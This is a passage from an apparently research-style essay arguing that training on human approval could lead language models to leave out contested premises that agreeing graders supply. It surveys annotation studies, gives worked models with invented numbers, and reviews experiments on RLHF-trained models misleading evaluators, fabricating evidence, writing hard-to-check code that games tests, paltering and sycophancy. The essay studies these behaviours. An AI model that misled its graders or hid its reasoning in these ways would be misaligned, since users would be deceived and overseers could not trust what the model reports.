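These results make embellishment from memory an unlikely general explanation of myside bias. Belief raised the quality ratings of good and inconsistent arguments by similar amounts but affected memory only for the inconsistent ones, so something else must explain why people preferred good arguments for their own side. However, the evidence that belief did not affect memory for good arguments is less precise than it should be. The paper reports a range of −0.04 to 0.28 around an estimate of 0.00, and this range is so lopsided that it is probably another misprint.

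The experiment provides less evidence about bridging premises. The researchers did not vary whether an argument stated its bridging premise, and they chose new statements that resembled other things people say about the topic rather than what each argument had left out. A reader could supply the missing principle in the *Roe v. Wade* argument, that the law ought to permit whatever is consistent with both rights, without recalling any further facts about abortion. A memory test would not detect that she had done so if she remembered adding the principle herself.

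### People who are looking for the missing premise

Computational linguists have collected missing premises from human annotators so that programs can learn to find them. These annotators know that a premise may be missing, so their answers show what readers can supply when they look for a gap, not what they supply unprompted. The answers also show how much readers differ in what they supply.

In 2016, Boltužić and Šnajder asked annotators for premises that would connect pairs of claims from online debates. The annotators had no further instructions, and their premises varied considerably in number and wording (Becker, Korfhage and Frank, 2019, *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts*). The overlap in wording between annotators was only 32% (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026, *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*). The annotators may have agreed more than this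 figure suggests, since two people can express the same premise in different words.

Becker and colleagues gave more detailed instructions. They took 719 pairs of statements from 112 short argumentative texts and had two trained annotators make the connection between the statements in each pair explicit, using as few simple sentences as possible. An expert then produced a final version from the two answers.

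In one text, the writer argues that capital punishment is not a solution because the judicial process may make mistakes. The annotation adds that judicial processes decide about capital punishment, and that mistakes don't lead to solutions. The second addition connects the reason to the conclusion, but it would count equally against prison or any other sentence that a court can impose by mistake. About 84% of the clauses that annotators added were, like this one, statements about a whole class of things, compared with 64% of the clauses in the original texts.

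Becker and colleagues measured agreement by calculating how far apart the two annotators' words were in meaning. The average distance was 1.97, compared with 1.89 in an earlier project on the German versions of such texts, after annotators had corrected one another's work and new annotators had merged the results. Becker and colleagues consider their figure sufficient, but it is hard to interpret because such a distance does not show how much better than chance the agreement was. They describe the annotators' training but do not report the annotators' opinions on the topics.

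The premise a reader supplies can determine which side a reason supports. Becker and colleagues describe a 2018 test by Habernal and colleagues in which each question offers two plausible, similarly worded premises that lead to contradictory claims. Similarly, a reader who hears that policy A confines the population might count this in favour of the policy if they assume that confinement prevents infections, or against it if they assume that people have a right to leave their homes.

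Pastor and Oostdijk studied whether readers agree that anything is missing. Their annotators read 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and immigration, decided whether each left a premise or conclusion unstated, and wrote out the argument. An omission counted only if the missing part took a disputed stance. For example, someone who refuses a vaccine because she wants to have babies one day assumes that vaccines cause infertility.

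Pastor and Oostdijk measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When three linguistics students tried an early version of the task on 36 tweets, their alpha for whether anything was missing was 0.018. It rose to 0.454 by the third set of tweets, after the researchers required the students to write out each premise and defined more precisely which omissions counted. It fell to 0.310 on the fourth set, where one student's work was inconsistent.

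Five annotators did the main annotation after further training, and each tweet received at least three independent annotations. Alpha was 0.516 on most of the tweets, and two annotators chose the same label 73.4% of the time. On a set of 186 tweets that all five annotated, alpha was 0.459 and pairs agreed 63.7% of the time. Agreement between pairs ranged from 52% in one batch to 91% in another. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute this range mainly to differences between the annotators rather than between the tweets.

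Every tweet in the published data has five votes, but outside the set of 186, two of the five came from validators who had already seen the three original annotations. Even so, all five votes agreed on only 35% of the tweets where the majority found a missing premise, compared with 69% of those where the majority found nothing missing.

Annotators who chose the same label sometimes had different premises in mind. One tweet called it an outrage that someone had used false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children. One annotator supplied the premise that doing so is outrageous and that something must be done about it. Another supplied the much more contentious premise that manipulating data and suppressing scientific scrutiny served an agenda of control, and a third thought nothing was missing.

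In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, a second study of the same tweets, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) report that the five votes were divided on 37% of the tweets. Individual annotators also had consistent habits. When the other four votes were unanimous, one annotator disagreed 1.4% of the time and another 16.5%.

Pastor and Oostdijk propose that some of this disagreement arises because readers who already hold the unstated assumption make the inference without noticing it, while others notice a gap and can question it. If this is right, the people who fill a gap most easily will be the least likely to report one, and the students who couldn't state a missing premise might have been using it all along.

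The tweet annotations are not enough to test this explanation, because Pastor and Oostdijk describe the annotators' ages, nationalities and academic backgrounds but did not record their views on vaccines or immigration. An annotator who found nothing missing may also have filled the gap without noticing, or may have seen no argument in the tweet.

Pastor and Oostdijk also estimated that a trained annotator would need about eight minutes per tweet, although the average tweet had fewer than 30 words. Annotators said that the quality of their work fell after about two hours a day. A grader reading answers at an ordinary speed can't reconstruct every argument this carefully, so if she fills gaps at all, she must usually do it faster and without writing the premises down.

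### Does agreement make readers fill more gaps?

Some evidence suggests that people object less to a disputed claim when they have to infer it. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a 2020 study in which Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues examined slogans from a 2006 Italian election campaign. Voters largely did not challenge claims that the slogans only implied, such as that the left would open the country's borders. When pilot versions stated the same claims openly, people resisted them immediately and found them implausible.

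This seems to conflict with the 2002 experiments, in which stating the premise raised an argument's rating, but an implied accusation against a political party differs from a bridging premise. Whether readers accept the stated premise may also matter. Stating it completes the argument for those who accept it but gives those who reject it something to attack. In their summary of the Italian study, Pastor and Oostdijk don't say whether supporters and opponents of the left reacted differently.

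The 2002 study came closer to testing whether agreement matters. The researchers varied whether the bridging premise was stated, and they measured each participant's attitude to each conclusion. However, they used these attitudes only to adjust the average ratings statistically, and they did not report whether a missing premise mattered less to people who agreed with the conclusion. None of the other studies discussed here both measures agreement and compares arguments with and without the bridging premise, so none can show that people fill more gaps when they agree.

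Researchers could test this directly by giving supporters and opponents of policy A either the short argument or the complete one, and asking whether the conclusion follows. Suppose supporters accepted both versions, while opponents accepted only the complete one. The supporters might have filled the gap in the short version, but they might also have accepted any argument for A. To check, the researchers could include an argument with an irrelevant reason, such as that A comes before B in the alphabet. Supporters who accepted even that argument would be showing belief bias, since no sensible premise could make its conclusion follow.

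Supporters who rejected the alphabet argument might still have overlooked the gap in the other one, because preventing deaths is at least relevant. The researchers would therefore also need a surprise memory test that included the bridging premise. If agreement leads people to fill the gap, supporters who read the short argument should falsely remember the premise more often than opponents who did, but if everyone fills the gap, both groups should do so about equally often.

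Supporters might also claim to remember any statement they agree with, so the test would need other new statements that they find just as agreeable but that do not connect the number of deaths to what the government should do.

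## How training on approval could favour gaps that graders fill

Training will favour leaving out a premise if some of a model's answers omit it and graders score those answers higher. If several people ask a model whether the government should adopt policy A, some answers will state the principle that a government ought to adopt the policy that prevents more deaths, and others will go straight from the number of deaths to the recommendation. If graders prefer the second kind, training will make it more common.

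Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a similar case. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. Most of the students who grade its answers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it, although nobody wanted to hide it from them.

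### An example with invented numbers

Suppose graders see either the short policy argument or a version that states the principle, and say whether they approve of it. All the percentages here are invented:

| | Approve the short version | Approve the explicit version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graders who like the conclusion (70%) | 85% | 75% |
| Other graders (30%) | 30% | 35% |
| All graders | 68.5% | 63% |

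These figures assume that some supporters of policy A dislike the principle when they see it, and that some opponents credit the explicit version for its openness. The short version wins by 5.5 points.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of graders who like the conclusion. Let $G$ be the approval that the omission gains among them, and $L$ the approval that it loses among the others. The omission pays when

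$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Here $G$ is 10 points and $L$ is 5, so the break-even share is one third. The omission can therefore raise approval even when most graders dislike the conclusion. If 40% like it, the short version wins by 52% to 51%.

It is uncertain whether $G$ is positive in practice. In the 2002 experiments with complete and shortened arguments, stating the bridging premise raised the average rating. If supporters and opponents both prefer the explicit version, omitting the premise lowers the average rating whatever the mix of graders.

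The break-even share also depends on how graders give their verdicts. A choice between two answers doesn't record how much better one seemed, so if every supporter picked the short version and every opponent picked the explicit one, the break-even share would be one half.

### How training magnifies a small advantage

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the theoretical optimum for training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model:

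$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability after training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by $\Delta r$, training multiplies the odds of the first answer relative to the second by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$.

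If the reward is simply the approval rate, the short policy argument scores 0.055 higher. With $\beta = 0.02$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{2.75}$, or about 15.6. A model that began by omitting the principle half the time would end up omitting it 94% of the time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used this value of $\beta$ for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used 0.02 and 0.03. But those systems did not use approval rates as rewards. On the logistic scale of a typical reward model, a lead of 0.055 means graders choose the short version 51.4% of the time. In theory, then, a preference too slight to notice could produce the same shift to 94%.

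The result is sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The omission rate would rise only to 63% with $\beta = 0.1$, but to 99.6% with $\beta = 0.01$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of training, each penalised for moving away from the previous round's model, have the same theoretical optimum as one round with $\beta/k$. Two rounds with $\beta = 0.02$ would therefore also give 99.6%.

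The result also depends on how often the starting model omits the principle. A model that omitted it only 1% of the time would end up omitting it about 14% of the time, and one that never omitted it would have no omissions for training to favour.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training can make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Part of the proof applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks, so it also covers a missing premise. Training makes omissions more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among answers that omit the premise than among answers that state it.

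This means gaps can spread even if they lower the average reward. Suppose explicit answers and answers with the gap are equally common before training. Every explicit answer scores 0.50. Nine in ten answers with the gap score 0.47, and the tenth is unusually eloquent and scores 0.60, so answers with the gap average 0.483. If $\beta$ is 1, training makes them slightly rarer. If $\beta$ is 0.02, training makes the eloquent ones so common that 94% of all answers have the gap.

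Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. If half the answers have the gap and all of those score even slightly higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of four will have the gap 15 times out of 16.

Real training only approximates the theoretical optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that developers fit reward models to limited data, and that model capacity and computing power restrict how far training can go. The 94% figure therefore shows how much a small advantage could grow, and is not a forecast for any actual model.

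### Why a stated moral premise can cost approval

People can like a conclusion for different reasons. Someone who supports policy A because it would protect hospitals may be happy with the short argument even if she rejects the principle that preventing more deaths always comes first. If the answer states that principle, she has a reason to mark the answer down.

Politicians face a similar choice about how much to say. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) asked a nationally representative sample of American adults to choose between candidates who stated their policy positions more or less precisely. On average, vagueness did not put voters off and may have attracted them. Voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was closer to their own views, but did not assume that a vague candidate from the other party was further away.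 In terms of the inequality, vagueness produced a gain among supporters and little or no loss among opponents, so the break-even share would be close to zero.

Later experiments suggest that the gain from vagueness depends on the speaker. In *Clear as black and white*, vague statements increased nonblack voters' support for white male candidates but not for black male candidates. The researchers argue that many of these voters project their own positions onto a vague white candidate but are less likely to do so with a black one. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas found that an ambiguous position on healthcare gave Kamala Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic presidential nomination. Among some participants, it hurt her against one of them, Elizabeth Warren.

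These studies show that people sometimes fill a gap in a speaker's favour, but the gaps were about what a candidate would do. A missing premise is about why something should be done, so the studies don't show that graders do the same when they read arguments.

Stating a principle can also change what readers think of whoever states it. Earlier studies found that people have less trust in someone who would harm one person to save several. The principle in the policy argument is also outcome-maximising, so stating it might reduce trust too. However, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, show that such views do not always reduce trust.

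On political topics, a stated value can make an answer look partisan. An article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a chatbot's answer that favoured abolishing the death penalty because this "shows that human life is always valuable". Users thought the answer leaned left, but it also left out victims' families and deterrence, so the stated value may not have been the reason. The underlying research used 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Instructing models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted and raised users' reported satisfaction. A model could earn that approval by presenting both sides fairly, or by keeping its recommendation and leaving out the value behind it.

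Graders' instructions might also discourage explicit moral claims. The contractors who graded InstructGPT's answers recorded on a form, among other things, whether each answer gave harmful advice and whether it expressed a moral judgment. The reward model was trained only on their rankings, but filling in the form could have made the contractors wary of answers that openly stated a moral rule.

### What a single step can hide

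Grading an answer step by step may not expose the missing principle, because that depends on how the answer is divided into steps. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), most current methods divide the text at line breaks or other fixed markers, and nobody has a principled way to find the boundaries. The short policy argument is one sentence, so these methods would treat it as one step. A grader might pass it because the forecast about deaths is sound, without asking whether the recommendation follows.

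Even if the method cuts the sentence at "so", the principle can't become a step of its own, because it isn't in the text.

Grading in smaller steps could even discourage a model from stating its premises. Suppose an answer passes only if every step passes, and the verdicts on different steps are independent. In the short version, 90% of graders pass the forecast and 90% pass the inference, so the whole argument passes 81% of the time. In the explicit version, 90% still pass the forecast and everyone passes the inference, but only 75% accept the principle. The argument then passes 67.5% of the time, even though only this version is valid.

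The result also depends on what the grader measures. In a pilot study for *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model scored each step of a moral argument from "completely immoral" to "perfectly moral". On that scale, a step that recommends saving lives could get the top score even if it didn't follow from anything before it.

### Answers that vary with the grader

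A reward model usually isn't given information about who graded an answer, but the prompt may contain clues. Someone who asks how to persuade the government to adopt policy A probably supports it. This helps predict the grader's opinion only if the prompt's writer also grades the answer or the graders tend to share the writer's views. On the website Chatbot Arena, people choose between two models' answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such data produces more agreement with users' mistakes than training on independent graders' choices. The same reasoning would apply to omissions that please people who already agree with the conclusion.

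With the invented approval rates, $\beta = 0.02$ and a starting omission rate of 50%, the theoretical omission rate depends on how many graders of a given kind of prompt like the conclusion:

| Share who like the conclusion | Advantage of omitting the principle | Omission rate after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −3.5 points | 15% |
| 33⅓% | 0 points | 50% |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 78% |
| 70% | 5.5 points | 94% |
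| 90% | 8.5 points | 99% |

The model can learn to leave these gaps without reasoning about its graders. If graders tend to approve the shorter argument when a prompt contains certain words, training will make the model more likely to leave the gap when those words appear.

Language models can pick up such clues. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models could reliably infer people's politics from online posts, including posts that were not explicitly political. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers described invented people to ChatGPT without stating their political orientation. It mentioned "economy" more often in answers to those with Republican views and "democracy" more often in answers to those with Democratic views. But a conversation sometimes contains too little information to infer the user's politics.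 *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a chatbot, asked to infer a user's politics, replied that it had no basis for a guess.

### What could keep premises in

Graders often prefer longer answers, and stating a premise makes an answer longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among those people choose in training data, although *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found the preference modest.

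Reward models differ in how wordiness affects their scoring. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five of them scored a correct answer to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one. One model did so 84% of the time when the correct answer was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise.

A preference for length also only weakly favours stating the moral principle, since another paragraph about the death forecast would add length just as well. And developers may try to remove the preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias in a reward model can redirect training towards others, so correcting for length might give any advantage from omitting premises more influence on training.

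Disagreement among graders can protect a premise too, sometimes even when most of them prefer the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a reward model fitted to choices between pairs of answers ranks each answer by how often it beats the others on average. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Imagine that graders also compare the two policy arguments with an evasive answer that recommends nothing:

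| Share of graders | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Short | Explicit | Evasive |
| 40% | Explicit | Evasive | Short |

The short version beats each of the other answers 60% of the time. The explicit version beats the short one only 40% of the time, but it always beats the evasive answer, so its average win rate is 70%. The reward model therefore scores the explicit version highest, although most graders prefer the short one.

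The pool of graders may be too small or too uniform for this to help. About 40 contractors supplied InstructGPT's comparisons and main evaluations, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey were under 35. On some moral questions, the members of a group like this could agree with each other far more than the public does.

Developers can also penalise missing steps directly. *MoReBench* (2025) pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with lists of what experts think good reasoning about each one must include or avoid. If such a list requires the principle that connects the deaths to the recommendation, an answer that omits it will lose marks, but the list may not require it. For *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), researchers told models to write similar lists and to avoid relying on explicit moral theories. Such a list could reward an answer for mentioning both deaths and freedom without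 requiring it to explain why one outweighs the other.

Automated graders may also have trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined how language models check clinical notes written by AI. When a panel reviewed the errors the models had reported, it confirmed 32.2% of the reported wrong doses but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. The paper's explanation is that a judge can cite the text that gives a wrong dose but has no text to cite for an omission.

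Training can also reward attention to missing premises. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a method for problems that lack the information needed for a unique answer. It trains the model to ask for the missing premise, give a conditional answer or decline to answer, instead of inventing the premise without saying so. The gap in these problems is in the user's question, not in the model's own reasoning as in the policy argument.

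### What the conjecture predicts

A high omission rate after training would not confirm the conjecture, because models can leave premises out for reasons unrelated to graders filling the gaps. They learn from human writing, in which complete arguments are rare. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, observes that experts often skip steps they consider trivial, and a model trained on their solutions may do the same. Graders or developers may also want short answers.

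More specifically, the conjecture implies that, for the same argument and answer length, a model should omit a contested premise more often when it can predict that the grader will agree with the conclusion. A general pressure for brevity would make omissions about equally common whether graders supported or opposed policy A. Belief bias alone would not produce this difference between graders either, because a supporter who approves every argument for policy A would approve the short and explicit versions equally.

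To test the prediction, researchers could ask a model for an 80-word argument in favour of policy A and change only what the prompt reveals about the user's views. The conclusion has to stay the same because the model might otherwise argue for A to supporters and B to opponents, which would be ordinary sycophancy. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a useful way to vary the prompt by independently including or omitting a user's identity and a stated opinion, which separates a response to what users say from a guess based on who they are.

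Even if omissions did track agreement, a model could have learned the pattern from human writing before any grader saw its answers. Speakers normally leave out what their audience already accepts, as Aristotle observed, and supporters of policy A are more likely than opponents to accept the principle behind it.

The two explanations make different predictions about a user who supports A but rejects the principle. Courtesy would lead the model to state the principle, because this user doesn't take it for granted. Training on approval would lead the model to omit it, because stating it would lower approval. Researchers could test this by describing the user as a supporter of A who doesn't think that preventing deaths always comes first.

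Researchers would also need to compare the model before and after training on approval, because who the reader is can affect what a model omits for reasons unrelated to approval. In *IatroBench* (2026), a study of omissions in medical advice, Anthropic's Opus model gave a tapering schedule to a psychiatrist but not to a layperson. That difference may reflect caution about who could use the schedule safely. If training on approval causes the omissions in moral arguments, the difference between what the model omits for sympathetic and unsympathetic readers should grow during training. It should grow more when the graders like the conclusion but object to the premise.

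## Experiments on models trained on human judgments

For the conjecture to be true, graders must sometimes prefer answers for reasons other than quality, reward models must learn this preference, and training must make such answers more common. Researchers have reported evidence for each step in language models, though some of it is disputed. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture's further requirement that some answers win approval because they leave out premises that graders supply.

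### More approval without more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a question about a long passage, then argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks had an answer key, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

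The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was fitted to people's evaluations of answers and arguments from an earlier study, and the other to users' choices on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model for them. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest benchmark tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

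They then hired 35 native English speakers to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. For 250 problems per task, they judged the model's work from before and after training without knowing which was which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

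| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Questions, reward from evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

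The model's accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the questions whichever version of the model had answered, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

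Wen and colleagues also trained the model on the answer key, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and people's approval of wrong answers increased much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning alone, had made the model misleading. But evaluators generally found this model's arguments unconvincing and often answered that they were unsure.

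### How the model misled people

After training, the model cherry-picked or fabricated evidence more convincingly, and its causal fallacies were harder to spot. It also argued more consistently for its chosen answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes ended up defending the other one. Wen and colleagues do not list missing premises among these tactics, but one of their examples has such a gap.

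The question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model argued for the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. As support, it gave a quotation, which the researchers classify as fabricated, saying that open access adds 1.7 billion dollars a year to the British economy. Even if this were true, it would not follow that publishers receive any of the money. The evaluator still agreed, writing that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Before training, the model had argued for the same wrong answer but explained more of its reasoning, for example that publishers might attract more submissions and so collect more fees.

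The paper cuts the quoted argument short, so a later sentence might have filled the gap. The evaluator may also simply have been impressed by the numbers. The researchers chose the example to illustrate fabrication, so it doesn't show how often training produces gaps.

The programs are a clearer case of hidden reasoning. After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated structures, which made them harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier, more readable program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test its evaluator tried.

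However, these evaluators were not filling gaps from their own beliefs, since nobody has a prior opinion about whether the Belphins, characters in one of the stories, are robots or aliens. The experiment could therefore show that training exploits what evaluators fail to check, but not that it exploits their existing beliefs.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the question-answering experiment and noticed that the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace the problem to the training code. It cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482 before the model received them, and the reward model did not receive the passage at all. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged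 that 86–88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question.

The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

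They then returned to the shortened passages and again withheld the passage from the reward model, but kept their other changes. Accuracy again stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full passage. But accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose, as it had when they re-ran the original experiment. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or on how it was prompted.

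The critics tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that the code had also shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain that model. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the original study probably exaggerates the effect.

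The original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that many developers' training software also shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate graders who don't have time to read long documents.

People approved more wrong answers after training, and the critique does not change that. But the question-answering model had almost no way to earn its reward by answering correctly. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a model becomes more persuasive when its reward cannot track accuracy, but poor evidence about models trained with a reward that can.

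The policy argument falls somewhere in between. There is no answer key for whether the government ought to adopt policy A, so a reward model can't learn to favour the correct recommendation. But a grader can check from the argument alone whether the recommendation follows from the death count, because the inference doesn't depend on a missing passage. The reward can favour valid arguments only if graders make this check instead of filling the gap themselves.

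### Misleading by leaving things out

A second experiment measured paltering, which is closer to omission. Paltering means using literally true statements to mislead, for example by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. A reader who concludes that the fund is a good investment has to assume that the risks are acceptable, much as a reader of the policy argument has to assume that the number of deaths settles the matter.

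In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared small language models before and after training them for users' immediate satisfaction. The main test had 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios in which the model had information on some or all of the products' features and the shopper could see only their prices. After training, over 80% of the replies received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. Paltering (misleading people with true statements) increased by 57.8%, but by only 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and 4.1% on political prompts.

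Training also increased unsupported claims. When one model had no information about whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. Liang and colleagues estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had changed what the model told shoppers much more than it had changed these estimates.

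Another language model labelled the replies for paltering, and it is unclear how reliable its labels are. In studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people agreed with each other about such labels only slightly more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18), although the model matched the majority 70–90% of the time.

The shopping test also differs from the policy argument in that the shopper can't know what the model left out, whereas a reader of the policy argument can work out the missing principle. And all the shoppers wanted a cheap product with a certain feature, so the test could not show whether the model left out different things for people with different beliefs.

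When the researchers added a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint to the political prompts, paltering by one Llama model rose from 0% to 19% of its answers. But they did not compare the effect before and after training. The result also doesn't show that the model hides more from readers who agree with it, because the added viewpoint may also have changed which position the model argued for.

### Do graders prefer agreement?

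Sycophancy is a model's tendency to match or flatter the user's views even when this makes its answer worse. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers define the term inconsistently and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from ordinary personalisation.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to the human choices used in training. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they analysed HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers, which the AI company Anthropic uses for training research. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on a model of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. *PARROT* (2025) adds that sycophantic replies were preferred in nearly half of the hard cases involving a misconception.

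Counting how often answers agree with the user can mislead, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid and contested ones. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three collections of human choices agreed with the user. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's grades matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

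They then calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, for instance, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. In the rest there was no difference. The table shows the margins overall and for some kinds of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
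| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which casts doubt on the idea that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. Their conclusion seems right for the data as a whole, but less so for moral questions. The two largest margins they report on Chatbot Arena are for contested and invalid moral claims, and a request for advice about policy A would usually involve a contested moral claim.

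These margins don't prove that agreement caused people's choices, since an agreeable answer may also be better written. They also depend heavily on who is asked. Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, shows almost no preference for agreement. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, users grade the answers they receive.

One of the seven response types in this study is "omission", which means failing to raise relevant concerns about the user's claim. It counts as more agreeable than a neutral reply but less so than an endorsement. A model that tells a supporter of policy A that she is right, without mentioning the two years of confinement, would commit an omission in this sense. But an objection to the user's claim is different from a premise of the model's own argument. The margins also combine all seven types, so they don't show whether people like omissions in particular.

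The study also found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A previous conversation with someone else also raised it, so the models were not responding only to the user's views. A long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered it.

### Moral and personal advice

Personal dilemmas rarely have agreed correct answers, so researchers often compare models' responses with people's. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. It also reports that users preferred sycophantic answers, and warns that training models on users' immediate reactions could make them more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't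 show whether the models or the people judged each case correctly.

An error is clearer when a model approves of both sides of the same dispute. *PARROT* describes a benchmark called ELEPHANT, in which 11 models were tested on 10,404 queries and often endorsed incompatible moral claims. If a model tells each of two quarrelling neighbours that the other is to blame, at least one answer must be wrong, and we can see this without knowing who started the quarrel.

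Models may also change their moral verdicts depending on who is asking. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) studied this in two small models from OpenAI and Google. If a model can adjust its verdict to the user, it could in principle adjust its premises too.

### Agreeing is not the same as hiding a premise

A model can agree with its users without hiding anything from them. Suppose it tells a supporter of policy A that she is right, because a government should adopt whichever policy prevents more deaths. It then tells a supporter of policy B that he is right, because a government should confine as few people as possible. This is sycophancy, but each user can see the principle behind the advice and reject it.

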